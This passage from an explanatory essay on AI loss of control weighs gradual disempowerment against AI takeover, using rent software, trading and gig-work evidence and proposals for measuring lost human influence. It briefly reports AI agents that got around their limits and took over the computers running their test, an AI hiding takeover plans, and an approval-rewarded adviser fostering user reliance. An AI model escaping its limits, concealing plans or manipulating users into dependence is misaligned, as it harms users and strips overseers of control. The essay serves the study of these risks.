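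The row about owners matters most for policy. Much safety research is about alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals people intend. Success would remove most of the danger of a takeover, but it wouldn't end a price war between two sellers whose programs both follow instructions perfectly. An aligned program could warn its owner that the war was costing both sellers money, but it couldn't make the rival stop. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI separately isn't enough, and that people also have to keep the economy and the state responsive to them.

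Warning signs would be hard to act on in both cases. An AI planning a takeover would try to hide it. Gradual disempowerment would show up in company accounts and job figures, but each change would look small and sensible, and most would save someone money.

The exit-cost formula helps explain the last row. As firms automate, hand-run alternatives close and people forget how to run them, so being outside the automated system becomes less valuable. Each year, people would lose more by leaving, even if the system itself got no better.

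Competition also links the two fears. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano said in his second lecture that there would be risks in not using AI systems while rivals used them. The pressure that pushes firms to automate therefore makes it harder for a company or country to slow down to avoid an AI takeover.

### When do many systems act as one?

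A group of systems is closer to being a single controller if one party can change them all, if they pursue a shared aim, and if they would act together against someone trying to stop them. Most automated markets meet only some of these conditions or none.

Rent software comes fairly close to a single controlling AI. RealPage can change its program for every customer with one update, and Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords using the same program priced as if they were maximising their joint profit. But people run RealPage, and they answer to courts. A shared vendor makes coordination easier, but it also lets a regulator change the rules for many landlords with a single settlement.

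Six firms won most of London's speed races, but they compete with one another rather than acting as one. If one closed, the other five would take most of its profits. No firm can stop the races by itself, but an exchange can, by changing its trading rules to hold batch auctions instead of trading continuously.

AI agents built on the same model can act alike without coordinating, so they are easy to mistake for a coordinated group. The simulated freight agents crowded onto the same few hauliers, whereas a single planner would have spread the loads out, which shows that the agents were thinking alike but not working together. Similarly, when several employers use one vendor's test scores, they can all reject the same applicant without knowing of each other's decisions.

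Agents that can message one another may start to coordinate, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The attack fit the description of a single controlling AI better than any of these markets does, because the agents shared a task, got around the limits on them and took over the computers running their test. OpenAI says it has since changed how it tests and protects its agents.

The single controller might also be a person or a company. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts rated risks, quotes one who imagined people handing more and more decisions to the same tools, owned by the top two AI companies. Those companies would gain influence even if their tools always obeyed them. Another expert expected people to lose track of millions of interacting agents, in which case nobody would gain control.

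### Control of AI and control of outcomes

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who write about losing control rarely define it. The paper defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If litigants flood the courts with fake AI-generated evidence, judges become less able to find the truth, even though no AI is running the courts.

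Losing control of an AI is therefore different from losing control of what happens, and either can occur without the other:

| | People keep control of the outcome | People lose control of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **People control the AI** | A fund's algorithm buys shares at a normal price | The flash crash of 2010; gradual disempowerment |
| **People lose control of the AI** | An AI agent gets out of its test, and its developers stop it before it does any harm | Takeover |

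The seller's algorithm in the flash crash followed its instructions throughout. Gradual disempowerment would be like a slower version of that crash, spread over most of society and with no recovery. Some AI systems would probably misbehave along the way, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

Chin and colleagues also stress that control depends on who has it and at what level. A landlord who uses RealPage may have more control over his income than before, while a tenant in Irvine has less control over her rent. The evidence from rents, marketplaces and gig work mostly shows this kind of shift in power from some people to others. Kulveit and colleagues predict that the landlords would eventually lose control too.

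### Does today's evidence support the gradual fear?

Much of the harm researchers have measured so far comes from firms with market power, and governments already have laws against abusing it. American prosecutors have changed how RealPage uses landlords' data, and Germany has banned Amazon's price caps, though Amazon is appealing. But competition law generally requires an agreement or a dominant firm. The Las Vegas hotels won their case because they had bought the same program independently, and in Brown and MacKay's model a slow seller raises its price without agreeing to anything. If thousands of firms caused harm by automating separately, there might be nobody to sue.

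People also still own these systems. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions to AI doesn't disempower people while they can replace the system and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. A landlord who dislikes his software can cancel it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that freedom to mean little in practice, because a firm that cancelled would lose out to rivals that hadn't.

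That prediction is about exit costs, and the evidence so far is mixed. Volant Trading gave up options market making because it couldn't afford to stay fast. Yet the Australian petrol chain that lost fast access to rivals' prices earned slightly more afterwards, and German petrol stations that didn't automate kept their margins. The gradual argument works only if slow firms lose out in most of the markets that matter, not just some. More capable AI could bring that about by making the gap between automated and human-run firms much wider than the gap between petrol stations that automate and those that don't.

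People depended on markets long before software existed, and they have mostly benefited. Hardly anyone in a city could grow enough to eat, and city dwellers are better off buying bread than farming wheat. Electronic trading made investing cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues can accept all this, because their claim is about why markets serve people. A bakery needs bakers and customers with wages to spend. If automated companies sold mainly to one another, their income would depend less on whether people could afford bread. The good record of markets is therefore reassuring only while the economy needs people, and studies of petrol prices and share trading can't show how long that will last.

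People may also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down, such as protest, political conflict and new laws. Renters' lawsuits, New York's law on rent software and Europe's rules for platform workers are examples of the second kind. These responses have been slow, with only four EU countries meeting the deadline for the platform rules, but gradual change leaves time for slow responses.

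Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people need leverage to resist. A government that raised most of its money from AI companies would depend less on its voters' goodwill. Jedlička also sees danger ahead, and expects that anticipation of very powerful AI could set off serious social conflict before such AI exists.

The weakest step in the argument is from systems being hard to opt out of to humans losing control, which no study has shown. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a chain in which AI takes over important decisions, people lose real influence, and then they lose every realistic way of getting it back. Each step needs its own evidence, and a $25 monthly rent premium from pricing software is evidence for the first step at most. The public can also keep control of a system that each person finds hard to avoid. A tenant in Irvine can hardly avoid software-priced buildings by moving within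 the suburb, but her state can restrict the software.

In incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, AI systems broke rules and worked together, but none of them tried to overpower a government, so the argument for a takeover also has a gap. That argument and the one about economic pressure both depend on AI becoming much more capable than people at most kinds of work. Someone who expects that soon has reason to worry about both, since careful alignment would leave the economic pressure in place.

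### Can anyone measure the shift?

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that no widely accepted measure exists. They propose counting decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a question. Analysts would track how these groups are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them.

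Suppose a pension fund's investment committee has five votes and any three can decide. There are ten possible groups of three. If the fund gives some of the votes to AI systems, the groups change as follows:

| AI votes out of five | Groups with only people | Mixed groups | Groups with only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

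With two AI votes, the three people can still decide alone if they all agree. With three AI votes, the people can't decide alone, but the AI systems can. This change wouldn't show up in a count of the votes needed for a decision, because the fund still needs three.

An AI with no vote on an investment committee could still choose which investments the committee discusses. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control and treat it as a separate way for people to lose influence. Amazon's ranking has a little of this power over shoppers, who make the final choice but mostly from the products near the top.

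Their model also has an end state in which a single coalition settles every question. Gradual disempowerment could therefore lead to something like Bostrom's singleton without anyone seizing power.

Other proposals rely on simpler measures. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money AI spends without supervision. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests measuring how often people overrule AI in software operations and whether financial firms' automated trades become irreversible before anyone has properly reviewed them.

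Such counts can mislead, because using AI often gives people more power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online essay, points out that programmers who let AI write all their code aren't powerless for that reason alone, and many would be pleased to get so much done. The essay suggests testing human overseers by sending them AI decisions they should reject. If a property manager approved a deliberately absurd rent, his employer would learn more than from his usual override rate.

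Researchers have made more progress studying the effects on individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. It looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, push them into judgments that weren't their own, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, the risk of a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

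Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users gave them better ratings than average. The rise could reflect a change in who left ratings. The study measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how a person might come to rely on an AI that can only give advice. Let ε be the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it becomes:

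new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, the person's reliance, ε, climbs from zero towards two-thirds. If the AI stops building reliance, ε falls by 5% a round, so the person gradually regains their independence but doesn't recover what they lost in the meantime.

An AI that earns a reward whenever a person approves of its advice can sometimes earn more in the long run by making the person rely on it. In one of Oberman's examples, the AI's best strategy is never to build reliance in a fifteen-round conversation, but to build it in a sixteen-round one. A company that tested the AI only in short conversations would miss the problem. Oberman's index of disempowerment compares what the person could have achieved alone with what they can now expect. It covers one person and one adviser,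 and Oberman hasn't yet applied it to real users.

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, another proposal, would track how much power companies and others have to shape AI itself. That could show whether a few owners were gaining influence, but not whether tenants or voters were losing it.

None of these indices yet tracks people's influence over a whole economy. A single organisation could start by assessing whether it could restore human decision-making if it had to, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend. For example, a property company could have its managers set rents without software for a month. If they managed this with little loss to the company, the company would depend on the software less than a 90% acceptance rate suggests.
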